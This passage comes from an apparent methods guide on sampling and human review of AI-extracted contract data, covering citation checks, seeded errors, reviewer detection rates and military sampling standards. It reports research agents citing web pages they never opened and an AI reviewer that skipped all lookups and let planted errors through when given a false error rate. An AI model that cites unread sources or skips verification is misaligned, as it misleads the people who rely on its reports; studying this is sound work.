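General disclaimers do much less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI mistakes. In one, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. Describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and improved both error detection and people's reliance on the system in three kinds of task. For the termination notice field, the company could therefore replace "AI can make mistakes"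 with a note that the system sometimes returns the notice period for unpaid invoices.

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most of these studies recorded only whether people followed the AI's advice, not whether they doubted or checked it. They distinguish trying to verify an answer from finding the error, which is the same distinction as that between o and d₁.

### A quotation can be real and still not support the value

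When an extraction system returns the exact words it relied on, software can check whether those words are in the document. The software removes differences in spacing, hyphens and line breaks, then searches the text of the cited page. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system for building scientific datasets. SCILIRE uses approximate matching to compare each cell with the source and shows the reviewer how close the match is. Approximate matching tolerates scanning errors and page breaks, but it can also miss a single changed digit.

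Whether a quotation supports the value is a different question that someone has to judge. The entries in the invented contract show how the two questions can have different answers.

| Field | Are the quoted words in the contract? | Do they support the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law: England and Wales | Yes, on the cited page | Yes |
| Termination notice: 30 days | Yes, on the cited page | No, they apply only to unpaid invoices |
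| Expiry date: 31 March 2028 | Yes, but on page 4 instead of page 1 | Yes |
| Annual contract value: $1.2 million | Clause 6.1 is real, but gives no annual figure | No |

Software can handle most of the middle column. If it doesn't find the expiry date on page 1, it can search the rest of the contract, find the date on page 4 and correct the citation before a reviewer opens it. It can also check whether the value appears in the quotation, which would flag the annual contract value. This check does not suit values the model has to work out, such as a "yes" for automatic renewal or a date calculated from a start date and a term.

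The termination notice would pass all these automatic checks. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give a similar example from their tool for reviewing summaries of witness testimony. A summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million and cited testimony that mentioned the amount but not life insurance. The tool rated the citation accurate but insufficient. A language model produces these ratings, so they can be wrong, and the researchers have not tested the tool with lawyers.

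AI systems can now easily produce real citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1–2% of the citations in chatbots' answers from web searches were invented. But a real citation doesn't prove that the system read the source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that, on one set of questions, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 opened 12 of the 1,277 web pages it cited, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 opened 28% and an agent called QUEST opened 74%. The agents may still have seen some text from the unopened pages in their search results.

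The company should therefore be careful how it labels an automatic match. "Words found on page 11" is accurate and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. A green tick marked "verified" on the 30-day notice period would be misleading, and it would appear on the errors that are hardest to notice.

How software searches for a passage can also hide an error. Irons and colleagues searched with the words of the answer, including the wrong ones. If a program searches the contract for "termination notice 30 days", it will tend to return clause 14.2, where the 30 days appear, instead of the clause with the general period of 90 days. Searching for "termination notice" without the value is more likely to return both clauses, and a reviewer who sees both will notice the conflict.

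### Choosing what to show

| What the reviewer sees beside the value | What the evidence suggests | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Page number or link | People often don't open it, and it raises trust anyway | As a way to reach the full document |
| Short passages | Fast, with a detection rate of about 81% in the CSIRO experiment, but people reject more right values | Simple fields that one clause settles |
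| Highlighted clause within its full page | No direct comparison with the other displays, but the full article worked best for complex answers | The default, and essential for fields with exceptions |
| AI explanation | Fastest, with a detection rate of about 41% | Only after the reviewer has decided |
| Warning that a value may be wrong | People believe it | Choosing which values to check first |

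The recommendation to highlight a clause within its page is an inference from several results. Highlighting should let reviewers check as quickly as they would with a passage alone while still seeing the surrounding text, and it needs no click. The surrounding text matters because a passage that ends at "30 days' written notice" could leave out the words that limit the clause to unpaid invoices.

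The evidence from professionals is thin. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing summaries and increased their trust in the system. These changes are benefits only if the summaries needed less editing and the system deserved the trust. The company could compare two displays on its own contracts by giving each reviewer a random mix of both, then counting missed errors and false rejections separately. In the CSIRO experiment, judging by time and confidence alone would have favoured the AI explanation.

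### What the reviewer should record

A tick in a box doesn't show whether the reviewer read the clause. For each value, the company should keep the following:

- **The verdict on the value:** right, wrong, unsupported or impossible to tell. The last option stops people from guessing when the passage is unclear.
- **What the contract says:** the reviewer types the value and its page, ideally before seeing the AI system's answer. At ten seconds each, this adds less than an hour to a sample of 306.
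- **The verdict on the citation:** correct, real but insufficient, or in the wrong place, recorded separately from the verdict on the value.
- **What was on the screen:** the software logs the display, whether the reviewer opened the full document, the time taken and any warning or explanation shown before the verdict.

Typing the value is the most useful of these, because a reviewer can't do it without finding the clause. A second person can also compare the typed value with the contract. Opening times are weaker evidence, since a page can stay open while the reviewer looks elsewhere. But an approval after three seconds with the document closed is a good reason to check that value again.

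Even a complete record leaves out the errors that reviewers looked at and missed, so a sample with no recorded errors is weaker evidence than it appears.

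## Measuring reviewers' own mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that reviewers recognise every wrong value they check. If they recognise only a share d of the wrong values (the detection rate), they will reject about d × p of a batch whose true error rate is p. When 1% of the contract values are wrong and reviewers recognise three in four, the error rate appears to be 0.75%.

### How missed errors weaken a clean sample

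To allow for overlooked errors, the company replaces p with d × p in the formula for zero-error plans:

(1 − dp)^n = 0.05, or roughly n = 3/(dp)

The table applies this to the detection rates implied by the CSIRO experiment with news articles.

| What reviewers saw | Detection rate | Clean checks needed for "below 1%" | What 299 clean checks support |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Perfect reviewer) | 100% | 299 | below 1.0% |
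| Three passages | 80.7% | about 370 | below 1.2% |
| Full article | 73.7% | about 405 | below 1.4% |
| AI explanation | 40.5% | about 740 | below 2.5% |

Missed errors do more harm to plans that allow a few errors. The plan (306, 10) should accept a batch with 5% wrong values about 10% of the time. If reviewers catch 74% of the errors, it accepts such a batch about 42% of the time. Restoring the 10% rate takes about 420 checks, with ten errors still allowed. The company can correct for missed errors this way only if it knows the detection rate.

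### False alarms

Reviewers also reject some values that are right. If f is the share of right values that they reject, then

apparent rate = d × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (apparent rate − f)/(d − f).

This is the correction used earlier for an AI judge's verdicts. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose reviewers reject 31 of the 306 minor values, or 10.1%, and that d is 74% and f is 9%, as they were with the full article in the CSIRO experiment. The estimated error rate is (0.101 − 0.09)/(0.74 − 0.09), or 1.7%. About 27 of the 31 rejected values were probably right.

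This estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the true value of f were 8%, the error rate would be 3.2%, and if it were 10%, the error rate would be 0.2%. When errors are rare, almost every value is right, so a small change in f changes the number of false alarms by more than the number of real errors. Measuring f precisely enough would take thousands of checks on values known to be right.

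Having a second person recheck only the rejected values takes much less time, about an hour for all 31. This settles which values are really wrong and brings f close to zero, leaving only the detection rate to correct for. If five are wrong, the apparent rate is 1.6% and the corrected rate is 1.6%/0.74, or 2.2%. The 95% upper limit rises from 3.4% to 4.6%, still below the 5% limit for minor fields. This assumes that the detection rate is known exactly.

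### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a detection rate measured when many values are wrong may be too high for a table with few errors. Psychologists have studied this low-prevalence effect mostly with images. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

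The effect also occurs among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

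Wolfe and colleagues (2007) argue that after hundreds of harmless pictures, people want stronger evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. They attribute the effect to this stricter standard, not to a loss of ability. Haste also causes some misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although later experiments with harder images still found the effect. A review screen should therefore at least have a "go back" button.

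If 2% of the minor values are wrong, a reviewer sees on average one wrong value in every 50, or one about every 100 minutes. At 1%, the gap is more than three hours. If detection fell as much as it did among the radiologists, from 88% to 70%, a 1% limit would require about 430 clean checks instead of about 340.

These figures may not carry over to extracted facts. A contract reviewer compares one value with one clause and doesn't have to search a picture, so there is less to overlook. But a reviewer who has approved 49 values in a row has the same reason to expect the next one to be right.

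### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments showed otherwise. People without the aid were better at monitoring.

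For the contracts, this would mean approving the 30-day termination notice because the system returned it, even though the 90-day clause is on the same page. The bias differs from the low-prevalence effect, which can occur without an automated suggestion, but a system with a 1% error rate encourages both because its errors are rare and its record gives people a reason to trust it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial AI scribes, reports that delegates at a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator described clinicians checking AI-written notes less as the product proves reliable.

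Experiments by Irons and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues tested over-reliance on AI output directly, but at least 30% of the answers in both studies were wrong. Neither study shows how reviewers behave when one or two values in 100 are wrong.

### Physicians reviewing AI-written text

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) is the planted-error study closest to ordinary professional work. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Fox and colleagues, who cite the study in their work on AI judges, report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a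 third of both omissions and factual errors.

If reviewers detected only one third of errors, the number of clean checks needed would rise from 299 to about 900. But the physicians were handling patients' messages, while the contract reviewers only compare values with sources, so their detection rate may differ. Each physician saw only four errors, so the study provides little evidence of how much physicians differ. Errors were not rare, since 22% of the drafts were wrong, so the low-prevalence effect probably does not explain the result.

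A comparison from August 2026 suggests that clinicians also miss errors in AI-written medical notes. According to Fox and colleagues, Bergman and colleagues compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations across five countries. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. All the researchers worked with the vendor of the product they evaluated.

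The clinicians would have caught a quarter of the errors only if the automated reviewer had missed none and every note it flagged had contained a real error. In a related study, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed with one another only a little better than chance, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so there may be no settled answer to score either reviewer against.

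To measure how much the definition of an error matters, Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the same 1,295 suspected errors in AI-written notes twice. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any suspicion it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. If a company doesn't define "wrong", its reviewers' detection rate could change by as much even if they read equally carefully.

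A test that shows reviewers only suspected errors can't measure whether they would recognise a correct value. Fox and colleagues gave two clinicians 46 suspected errors, 13 of which the study's AI panel had rejected. Without knowing which ones, the clinicians called all 13 genuine errors, and they rejected only one of the 46. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with anything flagged. Only items known to be error-free could have settled this, so a test of reviewers should include some.

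Correction rates in daily work cannot replace such a test. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 UK general practitioners who use AI to write notes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes, and 16% said a tenth or fewer. A doctor who rarely corrects notes may be getting accurate ones or may be missing the errors.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong expectations

A reviewer's expectations can matter as much as what the reviewer can see. Lijo tested this in October 2026 with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs, each containing nine financial figures for three companies. Another Claude model had drafted the briefs, and some contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time, so nine lookups covered everything. It was told that a lookup would take three minutes and a missed error would waste ten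 hours.

In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained an error. When the reviewer had the correct error rate, it let no errors through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and none in 29 of the 40 reviews. It missed nine of the 12 errors, leaving wrong figures in 22.5% of the briefs.

Every missed error came from a review that never looked at a line exposing it. When the reviewer did look at such a line, it corrected the figure all 20 times. The reviewer checked fewer lines but judged them just as well. In a third set of reviews, the instructions also told the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified, which made little difference. In 26 of these 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing, and errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

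The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, because its reviewer was one model following the checking times and losses in its instructions. At a 3% error rate, checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes and prevents an average loss of 18 minutes, so checking nothing was a sensible response to false information. People rarely do this arithmetic, and a paid reviewer may open the source out of habit or duty. Lijo also notes that the experiment cannot show what happens when errors are rare.

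It does give a reason to test whether a reassuring accuracy figure makes people look less. Until someone has tested this, the company should not tell its reviewers that the vendor reports 97% accuracy, but it can tell them which mistakes the pilot found.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong value that someone plants among the items under review. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of their detection rate. The company could run the procedure like this:

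1. Pick 50 values that a person has already compared with the contract and found right. Otherwise nobody would ever check the values that the planted ones replace.
2. Save the original values where the reviewers can't see them.
3. Replace each one with a plausible mistake, using the types of error found in the pilot in roughly the same proportions. A 90-day notice period might become the 30 days that apply to unpaid invoices, with a citation to clause 14.2.
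4. Have a second person confirm that each planted value is wrong and looks like the system's normal output.
5. Mix the planted errors into the ordinary queue at random. Tell reviewers that the queue contains some, but not where or how many.
6. After the review, count the planted errors that reviewers caught, by field and by reviewer.
7. Restore the originals, have software confirm that no planted value remains, and only then release the table. Leave the planted errors out of the batch's error count.

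Planted errors need to be realistic because obvious ones make reviewers look better than they are. Irons and colleagues edited their planted wrong answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, because these left the same number twice in one brief. It caught only 44% to 67% of errors of the other types. A company that planted only the easy type would greatly overestimate its reviewers' detection rate.

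Convincing errors are also hard to make. For their benchmark of omissions, Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note. Only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

### How many errors to plant

The table assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors. Its fourth column gives the number of clean checks needed to support a claim of "below 1%" if the true detection rate is at the bottom of the interval.

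| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Clean checks needed | Planted errors plus clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 610 | 620 |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 512 | 532 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 446 | 496 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 420 | 520 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 404 | 604 |

About 50 planted errors is the best number here. With ten, the company knows too little about its reviewers and has to compensate with extra checks. With 200, it spends more time on planted errors than it saves on extra checks. The claim combines two uncertain figures, so it has up to about a 7.5% risk of being wrong, instead of 5%.

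Fifty planted errors are enough to estimate the team's detection rate but not each reviewer's. If five reviewers each see ten, one who catches eight could have a true detection rate from 49% to 94%. Comparing reviewers takes about 50 planted errors per person, which is realistic only in work that continues for months.

Where the company plants the errors also matters. Adding 50 errors to a sample of 306 values with a 2% error rate would raise the rate to about 16%, which would make the reviewers more alert than usual. The full check of the 15,000 critical values is a better place because 50 planted errors would raise its error rate by only a third of a percentage point. The company can mix the 306 minor values into the same queue and plant errors in both kinds of field. Evans and colleagues used the same approach when they spread their test mammograms over nine months.

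### Independent double review

Two people can also measure each other's detection rates without any planted errors:

1. Give both reviewers the same values in different random orders, and don't let them discuss the work or see each other's verdicts.
2. Have a third person settle every value that either reviewer rejected.
3. Count the wrong values that each reviewer caught and those that both caught.

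Suppose Ana catches 12 wrong values and Ben catches 10, including 8 that Ana also caught. Ana caught 8 of Ben's 10, so her estimated detection rate is 80%. Ben caught 8 of Ana's 12, so his is 67%. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other, which is rarely true. Suppose 60 of 100 wrong values are easy to catch and 40 are hard. If each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, the true detection rate is 69%. On average, both reviewers would catch about 58 of the same errors, so the method would estimate the rate as 58/69, or 84%. Comparing the reviewers' results also can't reveal errors that neither can see, just as comparing two AI models can't reveal errors they share.

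Double review can measure how often reviewers miss errors only if the sample contains a fair number of them. A sample of 306 values with a 2% error rate contains about six, which is too few. The main benefit of double review in such a sample is that the second reviewer catches some of the first one's misses. In the example with easy and hard errors, the two reviewers together would catch about 80 of the 100 wrong values, compared with about 90 if their mistakes were independent.

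### Blind review

Blind review prevents automation bias by hiding the AI system's value from the reviewer. The steps are the same as in the blind re-extraction used to find missed facts, except that the reviewer fills in only the fields selected for the check instead of all 20.

The citation has to stay hidden too, since a link to clause 14.2 would lead the reviewer to the wrong notice period. Blind review may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because the reviewer has to give an answer for every value and can't simply keep approving.

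Fox and colleagues give an example of a reviewer changing verdicts after seeing the machine's answers. A physician on their team graded the seriousness of 24 medical facts without knowing an AI model's grades, and agreed with the model on nine. Later that day the physician reconsidered the 15 disagreements with the model's grades and reasoning on the screen, and changed five to match. The researchers say the model's reasoning pointed to context the physician had not weighed in a first pass of under eight minutes. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the physician had simply deferred to the model.

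Without a citation, a check takes closer to ten minutes than two, so blind review is a slow way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If 2% of the values are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of them, about one approved value in 250 is still wrong. Finding ten such misses would take about 2,500 blind reviews, or more than 400 hours. Planting 50 errors takes a few hours of preparation and less than two hours of checking. The company should keep blind review for fields such as termination notice, where the AI is most likely to extract a plausible value from the wrong clause.

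### Feedback

In ordinary review nobody tells reviewers what they missed, so they have no reason to change how they work. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of improving detection of rare targets, and most failed. A short practice session did help, in which targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. They kept a better standard for deciding whether a target was present even after targets became rare again and feedback was poor.

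Airport security uses a similar idea. Software projects images of weapons into pictures of real bags and tells the screener straight afterwards whether they spotted the weapon. The company could copy both methods:

1. Start each session with ten practice values, about half of them wrong, and show the right answer after each one.
2. At the end of the day, show each reviewer the planted errors they missed, next to the clause that contradicts them.
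3. Show them the right values they rejected as well, or they may respond by rejecting everything doubtful.
4. Replace the planted errors before the next round.

The last step is necessary because reviewers learn to look for the types of mistake they have seen. If they have just missed three notice periods wrongly taken from the clause on unpaid invoices, they will look for that mistake the next day. A high detection rate on it will then be weak evidence that they catch the types of error nobody has thought to plant.

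## Deciding on the batch and estimating the errors that remain

After the reviewers finish a sample, the company has to accept the batch or do something about it. It also has to tell the table's users how many errors probably remain.

### After a pass

Suppose reviewers find 6 wrong values among the 306 they sampled from the minor fields. The plan allows ten, so the batch passes, and they correct the six. We can estimate from the sample that about 1,080 of the 55,000 values were wrong, or about 1,350 if reviewers recognise only four errors in five. Nearly all of these errors are still in the table, and the company has agreed to accept them.

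The six errors can help find others. If one of them is a place of signing that the model took from a letterhead, software can list every other contract where the same field cites a letterhead, and a person can correct those too. These corrections lower the error rate, so the batch still passes. But rerunning the whole extraction with a better prompt produces a new table, and the old sample provides no evidence about its error rate.

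### After a failure

Suppose instead that reviewers find 15 wrong values, or 4.9%, and the batch fails. If they correct those 15 and stop, about 2,680 wrong values remain. Reporting the corrected sample as a clean sample would be misleading, because it no longer resembles the rest of the batch, which nobody has corrected.

When a sample fails, *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military purchasing standard, requires the contractor to inspect every unit in the lot, find the cause, change the process, and then resubmit the lot. The company should usually look for the cause before checking every value, because rerunning the extraction on 5,000 contracts costs about $1,300, while checking all 55,000 values takes more than 1,800 hours.

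It has three choices, and the first is to check everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when this is worthwhile. Accepting a value unread loses L, the cost of an error, whenever the value is wrong. Reviewing it costs c, and the value still has a probability r of being wrong afterwards. Review is therefore better only if

probability that the value is wrong > r + c/L.

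In the minor fields, c is 2 minutes and L is about 50 minutes, so c/L is 4%. If 5% of the values are wrong and reviewers miss one in five of these, r is 1% and the threshold is 5%. Checking all of a batch that fails at 4.9% would therefore take about as much time as it saved. In the critical fields, L is 600 minutes, so c/L is only 0.33% and full checking is nearly always worthwhile.

The second choice is to extract the values again with a better prompt, model or scanner. The company should keep the corrections people have already made, which the new run would otherwise overwrite. Software can also quickly compare the new output with the 291 sampled values that were right. If many have changed, the new version has probably introduced errors.

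The third choice is to split the batch and deal with the bad part separately. This works well when errors are concentrated, as they were in a study by the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each of 780 drug changes whether the patient had started a new stage of treatment. It disagreed with clinicians on 56 of them. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant were 8.7% of the total but 34% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug were 62.6% of the total and 5.4% of the errors.

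Splitting a batch based on its failed sample can also be misleading. Suppose the contracts are of ten types, each with about 31 values in the sample, and 5% of the values are wrong in every type. Each type then has a 20% chance of showing no errors, so on average two of the ten will look perfect by chance. The company can use the failed sample to guess where the bad part is, but it needs a new sample from the part it hopes to accept.

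Checking a batch again after people have repaired or re-extracted it gives it another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a company accepts a table if a sample of 306 values contains at most 10 errors. A table with 5% wrong values passes about 10% of the time, so if the company changes something trivial and tries again, the chance that the table passes at least once is 19% after two attempts and 41% after five. The purchasing specification *MIL-DTL-642E* requires a stricter plan for resubmitted lots, and the contractor must keep them separate from new lots and disclose the earlier rejection. If the company allowed only seven errors on the second attempt, the 5% table would pass one of the two attempts about 11% of the time.

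### Tightening and relaxing the checks

A company that processes 500 new contracts a month can use the results from each batch to decide how closely to check the next. The best-known rules for this come from Military Standard 105, whose last version is the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). A civilian standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, retains them, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* uses one chart for both standards. The American Society for Quality (ASQ) describes Z1.4 as a system for a continuing stream of lots. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), Z1.4 is the current US standard and is due for revision.

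| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of any five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass with few errors in their samples, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting on samples | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

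After a stop, sampling can resume only when the producer has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened stage.

Each month's 500 contracts would contain about 5,500 minor values. The company could use (306, 10) as its normal plan and allow seven errors instead of ten when it tightens inspection. Each plan takes about ten hours.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Passes the normal plan | Passes the tightened plan |
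|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 73% |
| 3% | 69% | 30% |
| 4% | 32% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% |

If the system's error rate settles at 4%, about one batch in three still passes the normal plan. Two failures soon trigger the tightened plan, which hardly any of these batches pass. These rules catch a persistent problem that a single sample would often miss. But a good system can also be moved to the tightened plan by chance, and a batch with a 2% error rate then fails 27% of the time.

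A failed batch counts as a failure even if people later check all of it and correct every error, as *MIL-STD-1916* states. The rules track how well the process works, and correcting a batch doesn't improve the model that will produce next month's table.

Factories may complete several lots a day, so five failures under tightened inspection come quickly, but with monthly batches they would take about half a year. The company should therefore stop after two failures. It should not relax inspection just because five batches have passed. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires the producer to have corrected the cause of the errors first.

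The third edition of the ISO standard adds a stage beyond reduced inspection, called skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots entirely. Both the producer and the product have to qualify for it. It suits AI extraction poorly because a vendor could update the model in a skipped month, and it saves only about ten hours.

### Starting again when something changes

A record of ten good batches is evidence only about the process that produced them, and changing the model changes that process. Under the continuous production rules in *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors return to checking every unit when the units' configuration changes, when conditions become unstable, or after a break of more than three working days.

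For extraction, the process includes more than the model. The FRC's guidance traces faulty output to the model, the software that reads scans, the prompts, the source documents, and the way the parts combine, since one component can magnify a small error made by another. So the company should start a new series when any of the following changes:

- the model or its version
- the prompt, or the description of a field
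- the software that converts or searches the documents
- the type, language or source of the contracts

The first batch of a new series has no inspection history, so the company should treat it as an isolated lot. For isolated lots, the Department of Defense advises choosing a plan by its limiting quality, the error rate at which a batch will rarely pass. The plan (306, 10) fits this advice because the company designed it to pass a batch with 5% errors only 10% of the time. A new document type should have its own series, which can run at the same time as the old one.

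A restart should not erase a bad record, though. If a vendor replaces a model after several failures, starting again on the normal plan would reward the failures. For the same reason, *MIL-STD-1916* restarts inspection at the tightened stage after a stop.

Companies don't always know that a model has changed. To detect changes with little extra work, they can keep 50 contracts whose values people have already checked, extract those values again each month, and have software compare the results. A sudden difference is a reason to start a new series. The 50 contracts can't replace the monthly sample, since they don't reveal mistakes on new kinds of contract.

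These rules probably won't save the company much work. Reduced inspection requires ten monthly passes, and the model will often change before then, so most series will end too early to qualify.

### Average outgoing quality

If people check every value in each failed batch and correct it, the finished tables will on average contain fewer errors than the system produced. Average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the long-run error rate after this process. NIST gives the formula

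AOQ = P × p × (N − n)/N,

where p is the error rate before checking, P is the probability that the plan accepts a batch at that rate, N is the batch size and n is the sample size. A batch that passes keeps its errors, except those in the sample, which reviewers correct. A batch that fails ends up with no errors, so it adds nothing to the average.

The plan (299, 0) accepts a batch with probability P = (1 − p)^299. For large batches, the AOQ is then about p(1 − p)^299. Very clean batches have few errors, and very bad ones nearly always fail and get a full check, so the AOQ is highest in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 299p, or p = 1/300. At that error rate the AOQ reaches its maximum, the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), which is (1/300) × (299/300)^299, or about 0.12%.

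The limit is met mostly through the full checks of rejected batches, although people sometimes quote it as though the sample achieved it. At an error rate of 1/300, the plan rejects 63% of batches. With 5,500 values in a batch, reviewers would check an average of about 3,600, which would take 119 hours a month.

The limit also assumes that full checking removes every error. If reviewers recognise only a share d of the errors, fewer batches fail, because the sample looks cleaner than it is, and the failed batches keep a share 1 − d of their errors. The error rate left is then about

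p × [P + (1 − P)(1 − d)], with P = (1 − dp)^299.

| Error rate before checking | Left by perfect reviewers | Left by reviewers who catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| 0.33% | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.27% |
| 2% | under 0.01% | 0.41% |
| 5% | practically zero | 1.0% |

With perfect reviewers, a batch that starts with a 5% error rate ends up with a lower error rate than one that starts at 0.1%. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the remaining error rate keeps rising with the initial rate, and at an initial rate of 5% it is eight times the supposed limit. If reviewers also changed one in 200 correct values to a wrong one, every fully checked batch would gain about half a percentage point of new errors.

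The AOQL is also a long-run average, so it doesn't limit the errors in any one batch. A batch with 0.5% wrong values passes (299, 0) about 22% of the time, and nearly all of its errors remain when it does. The calculation doesn't apply if the company extracts failed batches again instead of checking them in full.

### Why a low error rate is not a clean report

Suppose the company's lawyers write a report for the board that uses 80 values from the table. If 1% of the values are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 80 are right is 0.99^80, or 45%. Someone might check five of them, find no mistakes and approve the report.

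Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much such a check is worth. They call a report reliable if every claim in it is right. A reviewer checks b of its n claims, chosen at random, and passes the report if all b are right. A reliable report always passes. An unreliable one passes if the reviewer happens to miss every false claim. With two false claims, the chance that the first is outside the sample is (n − b)/n, and the chance that the second is too is then (n − b − 1)/(n − 1). So an unreliable report passes with probability

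q = (n − b)(n − b − 1)/[n(n − 1)].

With five checks, q is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 22%, for a report of 10 claims. For 80 claims it is (75 × 74)/(80 × 79), or 88%.

The predictive value of a pass (PVP) is the probability that a report is reliable, given that it has passed. If g is the share of reports that are reliable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

PVP = g/[g + (1 − g)q].

If 1,000 reports contain 10 claims each and half the reports are reliable, all 500 reliable reports pass, along with about 111 unreliable ones, so 82% of the 611 passing reports are reliable. If each report contains 80 claims instead, 439 unreliable reports pass and the share falls to 53%, barely above the 50% among all the reports.

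| Claims in the report | Unreliable reports that pass five checks | Passing reports that are reliable | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

This is consistent with the earlier result that 59 clean checks support "below 5%" for a batch of any size, because the two calculations measure different things. The 59 checks concern the share of wrong values, and two false claims out of 80 is only 2.5%. The PVP concerns whether there are any false claims at all, and two are harder to find among 80 than among 10. When Bańka and Chudziak instead set false claims at 20% of all claims, so that their number grew with the report, the PVP fell only from 82% to 76%.

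They tested the formula on artificial reports assembled from two public collections of claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. Checking five claims per report let through 22.0% of unreliable reports with 10 claims and 88.0% of those with 80, as the formula predicts. The simulated reviewer used the labels to identify false claims, so the test confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about how people check real reports.

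The PVP needed depends on the stakes. If using a reliable report gains V and using an unreliable one loses L, a pass justifies using the report only when the PVP is at least L/(V + L). If L is nine times V, the PVP must be at least 90%, which takes 53 checks for a report of 80 claims.

The model assumes that reviewers recognise every false claim. If they recognised 80%, 34% of the unreliable 10-claim reports would pass five checks, and the PVP would fall from 82% to 75%. The model also treats all claims as equally important, so a misspelled address counts against a report as much as a wrong liability cap. The company can avoid this problem by checking every critical claim and using the calculation only for the rest.

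The model also ignores correlation between errors. If errors cluster, more reports will have none and the bad ones will have more, which makes a pass more informative than the table indicates. Clustering does not help, however, if reviewers tend to miss the same kind of error every time.

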